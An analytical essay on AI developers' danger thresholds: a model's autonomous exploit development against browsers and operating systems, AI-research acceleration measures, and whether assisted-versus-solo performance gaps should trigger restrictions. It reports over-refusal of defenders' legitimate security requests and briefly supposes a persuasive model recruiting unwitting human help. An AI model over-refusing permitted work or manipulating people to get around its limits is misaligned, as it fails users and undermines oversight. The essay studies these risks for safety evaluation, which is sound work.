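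Astra received a prompt stating the goal, along with the target's source code, working copies of the target, and common tools for studying software. It had web access and could delegate work to up to 64 subagents. OpenAI limited both the initial information and any later help, so detailed instructions at the start could not replace guidance along the way.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws and use one to give an ordinary account full control of the system.

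The wording of the threshold allows the use of subagents because it limits human help, not computing power. But their use affects who could repeat the result. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the 41 hours of the browser test, they would have worked a total of about 2,600 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. OpenAI did not publish how many subagents Astra used or what the runs cost.

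Astra achieved more than the models in the earlier campaigns with less human guidance, which is good evidence of a real improvement. The comparison doesn't show how large the improvement was, because OpenAI published no result for Sol under the no-help rules. Other tests also point to a real improvement. One set had 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, 21 of which had previously unknown flaws. Astra succeeded against ten of the targets and Sol against one.

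OpenAI could have measured the gap between assisted and autonomous performance by running Astra again with experts who were free to steer it. This decision didn't require that test, because success without human help was enough to meet the exploit condition. But without that comparison, readers can't tell from the published results whether experts would have made Astra only a little faster or enabled it to break into targets it couldn't manage alone.

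### Was the second browser attempt still autonomous?

The experts' request to adapt the browser attack could count as human intervention. Astra had stopped after succeeding against a weakened browser, and it succeeded against the official release only after people noticed that its target had been too easy and sent it back to work. On the strictest reading, the browser attack succeeded without human help only against the weakened version.

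A good reply is that evaluators had supplied the weakened copy, so the experts were correcting the test, not the model's research. An attacker who tried the finished exploit on the official browser would see it fail and could tell the model so without knowing why it failed.

The answer depends on what the experts told Astra. A request such as "Make this work on the official release" would change the target without giving technical advice. If the experts also named the missing protections, they saved the model some diagnostic work, and a less expert attacker might not have been able to give the same help. OpenAI reports that the experts identified the problem and asked for the adaptation, but it does not give the wording of their request.

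OpenAI could resolve the doubt by starting new runs against the official release with only the original prompt. It could use less compute by returning to the 29-hour point and replacing the experts' request with an automatic message that the exploit had failed on the official release. If Astra still succeeded, that would show the experts' diagnosis was not essential.

The operating-system result doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI reports no change of target during the run and describes the configuration as hardened. However, the attack started from an ordinary account on the machine, so an outsider would first need a way to get in. The result least open to dispute about human help therefore covers only one part of a complete intrusion.

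### How many hardened systems are "many"?

Two successful targets are a small basis for a finding about "many" critical systems. But OpenAI also had evidence from its benchmarks and from Irregular, which reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let an attacker run commands through a widely used database system.

Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category, Elite. Its average success rate on short exercises in evading defences was 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. Evasion matters to the attack condition because an intruder who sets off alarms may never finish an attack. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met, but the published evidence fits the exploit condition better.

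Both organisations' results can be right. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI gave it web access and many subagents. They also chose different targets, and neither published a definition of "hardened" that would allow a comparison. Seven failures are also limited evidence. If each Elite challenge had the same chance of success and the results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from 0% to about 41%.

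OpenAI's working exploits prove that Astra could defeat some well-protected software, and Irregular's failures don't change that. But a single success can't prove a claim about many systems. To judge such a claim, readers would need to know how many targets OpenAI's experts tried and how often Astra failed. OpenAI mentions "several" long evaluations and describes two successes, but doesn't list every attempt.

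OpenAI's summary of the finding is looser than its threshold. It describes a model that can develop exploits across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed an expert at one step in ten would fit that description but fail a strict test of "without human intervention". The summary also omits the threshold's requirement about all severity levels.

The finding was still reasonable. OpenAI's framework allows "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". GPT-5.5 and Sol had stayed below Critical because they had not produced full exploits, but Astra had produced them. Waiting for success against dozens of fully hardened systems would have meant developing the model under weaker controls. The public evidence supports the claim that Astra could break into some important, well-protected systems with little or no human help. The framework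 sets no number for "many", so whether Astra met that standard remains OpenAI's judgement.

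## AI research: thresholds that count substitution or acceleration

Astra's browser attack counted towards OpenAI's cyber threshold because the supervising experts didn't contribute ideas. Several AI research thresholds measure how fast people and models make progress together, so a developer's staff can help the model as much as they like. A model that has never finished a research project alone could still cross one of these thresholds.

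Developers set these thresholds because AI progress could speed up until dangerous abilities appear faster than anyone can test for them or build safeguards. If a laboratory makes two years of progress in one year, everyone else has half as long to prepare, whether its researchers directed the models or only watched them work.

### Replacing researchers or speeding them up

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could either automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, it evaluates models only on AI research, partly because faster progress there could quickly lead to all the other dangers its policy covers.

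One way to cross the threshold is substitution. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $4 billion would qualify, but models that did 95% of it for almost nothing would not, because they would still need people for the rest.

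The other route is acceleration. AI capabilities as a whole must improve at double the normal rate, research automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic compares the rate with two baselines, both without significant help from AI: the rate it would expect, and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. The rate must be double the higher baseline, so if the baselines were 10 and 12 points a year on some index of capability, the threshold would be 24 points a year.

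OpenAI and Google also have thresholds of both kinds.

| Threshold | What it requires | Can the model still depend on people? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models that can replace the whole research staff | No | Cost of the staff, within a factor of five |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Doubled AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | Yes | Progress without significant AI help |
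| OpenAI, High | The same impact as a strong research-engineer assistant for every researcher | Yes | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Probably not | Human scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A new model generation in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | Unclear | Progress in 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | Substantially faster AI progress through use of the model | Yes | Historical rates |
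| Google, automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI | No | About the same total cost |

The entry is "unclear" because OpenAI's definition describes Critical as fully automated AI research, but the lagging indicator measures only speed. A laboratory could meet the indicator by producing a new generation of models in four weeks instead of twenty, even if its researchers still steered every project.

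Google's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model might reach the threshold by replacing a small group with a narrow job. If it means every team, the threshold is close to Anthropic's substitution route, with a stricter limit on cost.

Crossing these thresholds has different consequences than in biology or cybersecurity. At its High level for self-improvement, OpenAI calls only for strong security controls, not for misuse safeguards to be in place before release. Google recommends tighter security for its automation level than for its acceleration level. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the model would gain less. A model that can replace a whole team would be worth far more to someone with computing power but no researchers.

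### Why twice the productivity is not twice the progress

In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic warns against equating doubled progress with doubled productivity, and gives an example of doubled progress. In a normal year, a developer might train with three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate of progress, the developer would make two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

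If computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so researchers would have to triple their pace to double the overall rate of progress.

Even researchers who work much faster may not triple their pace, because AI speeds up only some of their work. If it makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

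overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

If researchers spend 40% of a project writing code and 60% planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results, AI that makes the coding five times as fast makes the whole project 1 / (0.6 + 0.08) ≈ 1.47 times as fast. If algorithmic progress also becomes 1.47 times as fast while computing power grows as before, total progress is only about 24% faster. A survey could therefore accurately show a fivefold speed-up in coding at a company that was far below Anthropic's threshold.

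The relationship could also be more favourable than this. Models might free up computing power by making programs more efficient, choose more informative experiments, or let researchers test ideas that used to be too much trouble. The arithmetic doesn't rule out a doubling, but it means a developer has to measure progress separately from productivity.

### Forty-one bugs

OpenAI tests for its High level partly by giving models 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Experienced researchers took hours to days to fix these bugs. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, because it requires a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. Bugs waste computing power and delay the testing of ideas, so a model that finds them could speed up research considerably.

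GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% in April 2026, which was not a significant improvement on GPT-5.4, and OpenAI ruled out the High level. In September, OpenAI reported 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, still below its indicative threshold. Astra's score matches 32 bugs out of 41. If each bug was scored pass or fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 89%, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is less certain because OpenAI may have scored the two models differently. GPT-5.5's 50.5% doesn't match any whole number of bugs, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit.

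In a separate analysis of GPT-5.5, OpenAI looked at how success varied with the time a researcher would have needed to solve each problem. It counted any help that would unblock the user as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause or the fix. The model was still less reliable on problems that would have taken longer.

That rule makes a test of solo work measure assistance instead, since a person would have to finish the repair. It would be far too lenient for a threshold about replacing researchers, but it is arguably the better rule for OpenAI's High level, because an assistant that explains half of a problem may save a researcher a day.

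The GPT-5.5 system card also describes the High level more narrowly than the framework does. Under the framework, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. The system card equates the level with a "performant mid-career research engineer". A model could fall well short of such an engineer and still have the impact of one, for example by doing a few common tasks very fast for everyone. Evidence that GPT-5.5 could not match an engineer is therefore weaker evidence about its impact.

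To estimate the model's impact on research from its debugging score, OpenAI would need to know how researchers use the answers. Suppose a typical bug takes ten hours to fix, checking the model's answer takes one hour, and the answer is right 78% of the time. The average bug then takes 1 + 0.22 × 10 = 3.2 hours, about a third of the old time. But if debugging is only a fifth of a researcher's work, the overall speed-up is about 16%.

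OpenAI's other self-improvement tests also measure mostly what models can do alone. One, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, contained 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The best result OpenAI reported in April was 5.8%, from GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI later retired the test, partly because some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions. The low scores had made the models look weaker than they were, and OpenAI had used them as part of its case for ruling out High.

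In a newer test, the model gets one advanced chip and has to train a small language model to a target quality as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the test doesn't show an ability to plan and run training at full scale. In another test, the model has five hours to improve an existing small model by training it further. Both tests have a clear target and quick feedback, which researchers often lack when deciding what to try next.

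### Experienced developers with and without AI

In 2025, METR directly tested the effect of AI assistance in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, so it could compare the same people with and without it. This design suits this kind of threshold better than comparing separate groups, because programmers vary so much in skill.

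Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, but afterwards they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

METR reported follow-up results with newer tools in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A randomised trial can't measure AI's benefit on the tasks where it helps most if developers withhold those tasks.

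Neither trial provides much evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than the ones the developers used. The developers also did not work at an AI laboratory, where expensive experiments can take up much of the time. The first trial still gives reason to doubt self-reports, because even experts who had just finished the work were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

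### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Surveys of a laboratory's own staff have this problem and several others. Researchers choose which jobs to give to a model, so they remember it at its best. They may count time saved on extra plots or tools they would never have made by hand. They may also know which answers would oblige their employer to take expensive precautions. Anthropic asked sixteen employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Their answers were opinions about substitution, so they can't settle whether progress has accelerated.

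Figures on AI-written code are more objective, but they measure how people and models divide the work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by the autumn of 2025 and later three quarters, all of it reviewed by human developers. Google also said that people and AI agents had completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. However, companies naturally publicise their successes, and moving old code to a new system is more routine than inventing a better training method.

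*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two ways of interpreting such facts. Some observers see the beginning of a feedback loop in which AI improves itself ever faster. Others compare AI tools, used in work that people direct, to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people more efficient without causing explosive progress. Heavy use of AI is consistent with both views, which differ on what happens to the pace of progress.

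### Evidence from inside three laboratories

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the whole AI research process, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt, a technology news site, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A model can write nearly every line of a change and still need a person to tell it what to do and correct its first attempt.

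The 88% figure is good evidence that Google had not reached its automation level. It has almost no bearing on the acceleration level, because people could steer every change even while the pace of progress doubled. The lack of acceleration is the relevant evidence for that level. Decrypt also reports that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that Google attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment.

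A month later, Google DeepMind's chief gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could contribute a great deal in this broad sense while overall progress stays on trend, perhaps because improvements are getting harder to find. His interview remark is also weaker evidence than a measured index, unless Google publishes newer measurements that support it.

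The evidence from Anthropic points towards acceleration. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

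At face value, that puts Anthropic close to its own threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast, so the requirement that automation be a substantial cause would be easy to meet. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Models also improve most easily on tasks with clear answers, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

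METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The wording of the acceleration route also explains how Anthropic could declare in November that it had crossed the threshold, a day after judging that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet it, because the route covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected doublings makes sense when the danger is speed itself, but outsiders then have to check a prediction instead of a measurement.

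OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) sorts the company's measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much its staff use AI agents and how that use compares with the cost of human labour. The outputs include lines of code changed, research experiments and a capability index. The index is the closest of these to a measure of progress. Agent use can rise because agents have become cheaper, code can grow because agents write longer programs, and staff can run twice as many experiments without learning more from them.

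Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. This is evidence against full automation, but OpenAI could reach its High level with people still in these roles.

### Better measurements

A laboratory could measure productivity more reliably by randomising access to its newest model. Whenever a new model was ready for internal use, the laboratory could give it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the rest. Meanwhile the others would keep the previous model, so nobody would have to work without AI, which is the requirement that spoiled METR's follow-up. Judges who didn't know which teams had the new model could compare what the teams achieved. Ideas would spread between teams, and each trial would measure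 only the step from one model to the next, but a series of trials would be much better evidence than a survey.

To measure progress directly, a developer should choose a capability index and a baseline before looking at the results. It should also account for computing power, for example by tracking each year how much compute it needs to reach a fixed score. If that amount starts falling twice as fast, the speedup comes from better algorithms rather than larger computers. Staff numbers and logs of what models and people each contributed would help show whether AI caused the speedup.

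Waiting for such results delays the detection of an acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. If progress doubles in speed, the index is only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is within the noise of a comparison between two models. After a year it is 10 points above the trend and the doubling is obvious, but the laboratory has already made an extra year's progress.

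A developer therefore needs a lower threshold that it can act on with weaker evidence. Anthropic accepts in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. One could be an estimated pace of 1.4 times the baseline, the lower of METR's two main figures. It would have given Anthropic a reason to strengthen its precautions in October without first settling whether progress had doubled.

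## Whether a large gap should count toward a restriction

To act before a model crosses a threshold, a developer needs some sign that the model is close. One possible sign is a large gap between how well the model performs with human help and how well it performs alone. Some commentators think success with human help is alarming in itself, while others think the danger lies in the model's ability to finish the job alone.

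### The case for counting it

The argument for letting a large gap weigh in a restriction decision has three premises.

1. The part of the task that the model can't do is small, since some human help is enough to make it succeed.
2. An attacker, a better scaffold or the next model could supply that part.
3. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for the model to succeed alone will have them too late.

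The best reply to premise 1 is that a gap shows how much help raises the score, which says little about how hard the missing part is. Suppose that a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and that a model succeeds 5% of the time alone and 60% with help. Two very different models would get these scores:

| Where the model falls short | Success per step, alone | Success per step, with help | Whole task, alone | Whole task, with help |
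|---|---|---|---|---|
| At one step | Nine steps at 98%, one at 6% | Nine steps at 98%, one at 72% | 5% | 60% |
| Everywhere | All ten steps at 74% | All ten steps at 95% | 5% | 60% |

The gap between a model's results with and without a person's help may be large because the model can't complete one step alone, or because it is somewhat unreliable throughout. In the first case, the person helps only once, but possibly with the obstacle that has kept attackers out. In the second, the model can do every step, and more reliable work would close the gap. Evaluators can't tell these cases apart from the gap alone, so they have to look at where the solo runs fail.

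The commentator Zvi makes a similar reply in *GPT-5.6*, his review of OpenAI's system card for that model. He warns against confusing the ability to do any single step of an attack with the ability to carry out the whole attack. He thinks GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could do any step that Anthropic's Mythos could, but that Mythos was much better at completing an attack. If he is right, joining the steps is a large part of the capability. He thinks OpenAI set its Critical level slightly too high but had "the right idea". He compared the models as an outsider, using published results, and he notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests only on their own models.

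Premise 2 combines three possibilities that call for different responses. If attackers can supply the missing part today, the current model is already dangerous. If a better scaffold could supply it, the current model may become dangerous later, which matters most if people can download the model. If only the next model could supply it, the developer has little reason to restrict the current one, which won't change, but has reason to prepare safeguards for the next one, including controls on its training.

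The next model sometimes arrives quickly and can do what the current one can't, but a developer can't assume that it will. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on a type of hacking challenge rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Astra built full exploits about two months after OpenAI had reported that Sol could not. However, Sol had barely improved on GPT-5.5 in Irregular's exercises on evading defences.

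Hardly anyone disputes premise 3, but it supports building safeguards early more than it supports withholding a model. A developer can also pause when the evidence gets stronger, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's development, though noticing in time is difficult. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi gives the example of OpenAI's lagging indicator for AI research. If a new generation of models takes four weeks and that pace has to last several months, the lab will have produced about three generations before it can confirm that the indicator has been met. He concludes that such high thresholds make sense only if a developer acts when it thinks it might reach them.

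### Criticism of the autonomy wording

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, objects to the word "automating" in OpenAI's definition of its High level for cybersecurity. He says AI might "massively boost humans" before it can automate the work. He also thinks the Critical level is extremely high.

OpenAI's broad reading of High answers much of this objection, though OpenAI wasn't replying to him. But the objection still applies to the Critical level, which excludes a model that needs an expert's help.

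The best defence of that exclusion is that the safeguards for the two levels address different dangers. OpenAI requires the High safeguards at release, when outside attackers could start using the model. It requires the Critical ones during development also, when the main new danger is a model that acts by itself. An expert attacker can't misuse a model that only OpenAI's staff can reach, unless the attacker steals it or works at OpenAI.

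This defence would be stronger if High and Critical models received equally strong protection against misuse. But Astra refused far more of the test requests for forbidden cyber help than Sol did. If a model made experts much more dangerous but still needed their help, OpenAI could release it under the weaker protections.

According to a Frontier Model Forum report comparing its members' cyber risk thresholds, Microsoft's Critical level covers a model that enables a well-resourced expert to carry out novel and effective strategies against hardened targets. This is close to OpenAI's condition about novel attacks, except that Microsoft's version allows the expert to take part. Developers can therefore write a top-level threshold that counts assisted success, so OpenAI's choice to exclude it needs its own justification.

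Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that tests of misuse are really tests of a team of a person and an AI, and that looking at the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks". They don't measure the underestimate, but they cite an experiment in which making an AI more accurate by itself could make the team less useful. Solo scores are therefore an unreliable guide to what people can do with a model. Kulveit and colleagues would still keep solo tests, because those tests measure something different.

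In his post, however, Stein-Perlman also considers biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a developer can withdraw the model, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens. This is a reason to tolerate more uncertainty about a model on the developer's servers than about one that anyone can download. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, where the first successful misuse could be catastrophic.

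### The case against counting it

Some threats require a model to act alone. The Frontier Model Forum explains that the skill and availability of human operators limit assisted attacks, while an autonomous system could attack many targets at once without stopping. If a threat model depends on thousands of simultaneous attacks, one success with an expert's help is weak evidence that the AI poses that threat.

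Expert-assisted success could matter even if it doesn't scale, because an attacker may need only one success, for example against a power grid. The Forum also notes that companies' frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though such attackers may be able to do the most harm. A developer that dismisses expert-assisted success because it doesn't scale could therefore overlook the most capable attackers.

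Another objection is that false alarms take useful tools away from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, Sol responded to only 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploit chains, and the version for vetted defenders responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a new model for such work, responded to 95%. OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High, so defenders had lost nearly all of this help without any finding that Sol was Critical.

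A gap may also appear when defenders benefit most from a model. In a passage that Zvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This favors defenders, because attackers need a working exploit as well as a flaw, but OpenAI warns that the advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking. Zvi argues that releasing Sol quickly would probably make the world safer if OpenAI's safeguards can tell defensive from offensive use. On this view, restricting the model because of its gap would waste the time defenders had to prepare.

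The strongest reply is that overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Suppose that a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a needless restriction. Restricting the model is then justified if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. This conclusion depends on the figure of 20, which nobody has measured. The ratio should be lower if defenders would suffer more attacks without the model, but a false alarm does less harm if vetted defenders keep their access.

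The strongest objection to counting a large gap is that the person may be doing the part of the work that few people can do. In that case, a high assisted score mostly reflects the person's skill.

### Two tests with the same gap

A model might succeed 5% of the time alone and 60% of the time when working with either experts or novices. Without the model, the experts might succeed 50% of the time and the novices 1%.

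| | With experts | With novices |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5% | 5% |
| Person alone | 50% | 1% |
| Together | 60% | 60% |
| Assisted-autonomous gap | 55 points | 55 points |
| Uplift | 10 points | 59 points |
| Together ÷ person alone | 1.2 | 60 |
| Together ÷ better of the two alone | 1.2 | 12 |

The gap is the same in both tests, but the model makes a much larger difference for the novices. If 100 novices and five experts each tried the task once, the model would add an average of 59 successes among the novices and half a success among the experts. Evaluators can see this difference only if they also test people without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the person alone, the model alone and the two together, and propose both ratios in the table.

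The last ratio helps show whether working together achieved anything new. If an expert and the model tried separately and their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 52.5% of the time. Working together adds only 7.5 points. For a novice and the model, the chance that at least one would succeed separately is about 6%, so nearly all their success together depends on combining what each can do.

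The novices' result is therefore the better evidence for premise 1. Their contribution took very little expertise, so a simple script might replace them. If they did physical work in a laboratory, a script could not replace them, but real attackers could do that work too.

The experts' small uplift is less reassuring than it looks because success rates don't measure speed. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours per attempt alone and four hours with the model. In 40 hours, the expert would average 0.5 successes alone and 6 with the model, a twelvefold increase. A developer worried about experts should therefore also measure how long they take and the quality of their work.

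Small differences in experts' success rates are also hard to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. An evaluator would need roughly 640 experts in each group to have that chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, but only about 15 novices per group for a rise from 1% to 60%.

Ratios also have problems, because they depend heavily on how many people succeed without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues give an uplift ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to matter, but the experts here succeed too often without the model to reach it, as did the participants in Anthropic's planning trial. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has created a new ability and deserves the closest scrutiny. But if all 20 people in a group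 fail without the model, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. If 60% succeeded with the model, the true ratio might then be as low as 3.5.

### Three rules for a restriction decision

A developer could follow one of three rules. Suppose that it has set a cutoff of 50% on a dangerous task.

- **Ignore the gap.** The developer restricts the model only if it reaches 50% alone.
- **Treat it as an early warning.** If the model reaches 50% with help but not alone, the developer tests it again and prepares safeguards.
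- **Restrict on assisted success.** The developer restricts the model as soon as it reaches 50% with help.

The last two rules use the assisted score rather than the size of the gap, because the gap can shrink as a model becomes more dangerous. For example, the first generation of a model might score 0% alone and 10% with help, the second 5% and 60%, and the third 70% and 80%. The gap would go from 10 points to 55 and back to 10. A developer that watched only the gap would be less concerned about the third generation than the second, even though the third scores 70% without help.

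The table shows how the rules work for three kinds of threat.

| Rule | Misuse by novices | Misuse by experts | Harm by a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gap | Overlooks the main danger | Overlooks faster and better attacks | Tests the right ability, but gives little warning |
| Early warning | Too weak if novices already succeed | Gives time to measure what the model adds | Gives time to build controls |
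| Restrict on assisted success | Works if uplift is also large | May punish the model for the expert's skill | May restrict a model that can't yet act alone |

If the concern is misuse by novices, a developer that ignored the gap would see the model score 5% alone and release it, even though novices using it succeed 60% of the time. Treating the gap only as an early warning would also be too weak if the model were already on sale, because novices could use it during the retest. A developer that hasn't released the model yet can hold it back until it has the results. Once a sound trial shows large uplift, the developer should restrict the model, whether or not it can act alone.

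Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to reach its High level in biology. Among a million novice users, even 0.01% would be 100 people, although few of them would want to build a weapon. A 50% cutoff could therefore be far too high for the most severe threats.

Restricting a model because experts succeed with its help works badly when the concern is misuse by experts. The experts in the example already reach the 50% cutoff alone, so the developer would have to restrict even a model that contributed nothing. Ignoring their results would also be a mistake, because the model might make them twelve times as productive. An early warning gives the developer a reason to check this by timing experts with and without the model and recording which steps the expert does and which the model does.

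The developer also has to define "expert" for each task. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, thought GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to laboratory experts with limited computing experience. If evaluators tested only people skilled in both laboratory work and computing, they could miss this uplift.

When the concern is harm by a model acting on its own, a large gap can be a reason not to restrict the model, because it seems to need human help. As Zvi notes, OpenAI's framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. Restricting a model because it succeeds with help would ignore that evidence and could hold back a model that can't cause the harm by itself.

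A 5% success rate is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If nothing stops the model after a failure, 14 independent attempts give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and a company may run thousands of copies. The model might also get help from people who don't know what they are helping with. A model that was good at persuasion could recruit the human help it needed, and Zvi criticises OpenAI for no longer tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability.

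Failure with human help doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In Redwood Research's post on elicitation, Joshua Clymer notes that models may do worse when they imitate people than when they use their own methods. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. An expert who steers a model towards human habits could therefore lower its score.

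For this threat, the early-warning rule is the most sensible of the three. While preparing stronger controls, the developer can monitor the model's actions and limit which systems it can reach. These measures mostly affect how the model runs, so customers can keep using it for ordinary work.

Developers already use graded responses of this kind. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, describes Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier that Google added in April. A model that reaches one of these levels triggers an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. However, Google defines the tier by how severe the harm would be, not by how much human help the model needs. The tier has one level for weapons of mass destruction and another for a model's ability to undermine human control, but none for cybersecurity.

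Under the early-warning rule, a developer can acknowledge a warning and then do little, so it should decide beforehand what a warning will trigger. A reasonable minimum would be a retest of the model alone with a better scaffold and a larger budget, a test of similar people working without the model, and a deadline for having safeguards ready. If the deadline passes and the developer still can't rule out the danger, it should apply the safeguards, as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

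Preparing in this way need not delay every release. In December 2025, two months before it released its first model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach that level. It based this on the trend in its models' scores. A high assisted score would be a more specific reason to prepare in the same way.

### Signs that a gap is about to close

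The clearest sign of an elicitation gap is that software can replace the human helper. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI stand-ins for people in early tests because trials with real participants are slow and expensive. They warn that current stand-ins don't reproduce the tiredness, biases and variety of real users, but this matters little when testing whether the model still needs a person. If another AI gives the hints and the two systems succeed, they have done the task without human help, so evaluators should count the result as autonomous success and treat the earlier gap as an elicitation gap.

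The stand-in must not have any information that an attacker's software wouldn't have. If evaluators give it the solution, it merely passes on human expertise. They can check for this by using the same stand-in, without notes about the target, on tasks nobody has solved yet.

A developer can also track how much help each new model needs to reach the same assisted score. If one model needs an expert for two days, the next needs an expert for an hour, and the one after that needs only a novice, the gap is probably about to close. Publishing only the assisted scores would hide this trend, because they could stay at 60% throughout.

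Success on individual steps can give an earlier warning than success on the whole task. In the example of a model that is unreliable at every step, raising the success rate per step from 74% to 85% would raise the solo score only from 5% to about 20%, but another ten points per step would raise it to 60%. An evaluator who looked only at the solo score might think the model was still far from 60% when it had already made about half of the per-step improvement needed.

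If a single hard step is holding the model back, its average score over all the steps will be misleading. Evaluators should test that step separately, starting the model just before it and allowing many attempts. A rise in the success rate from 6% to 30% on that step would matter more than any improvement on the nine steps the model already does well. OpenAI named Sol's judgement in developing exploits as such a weakness.

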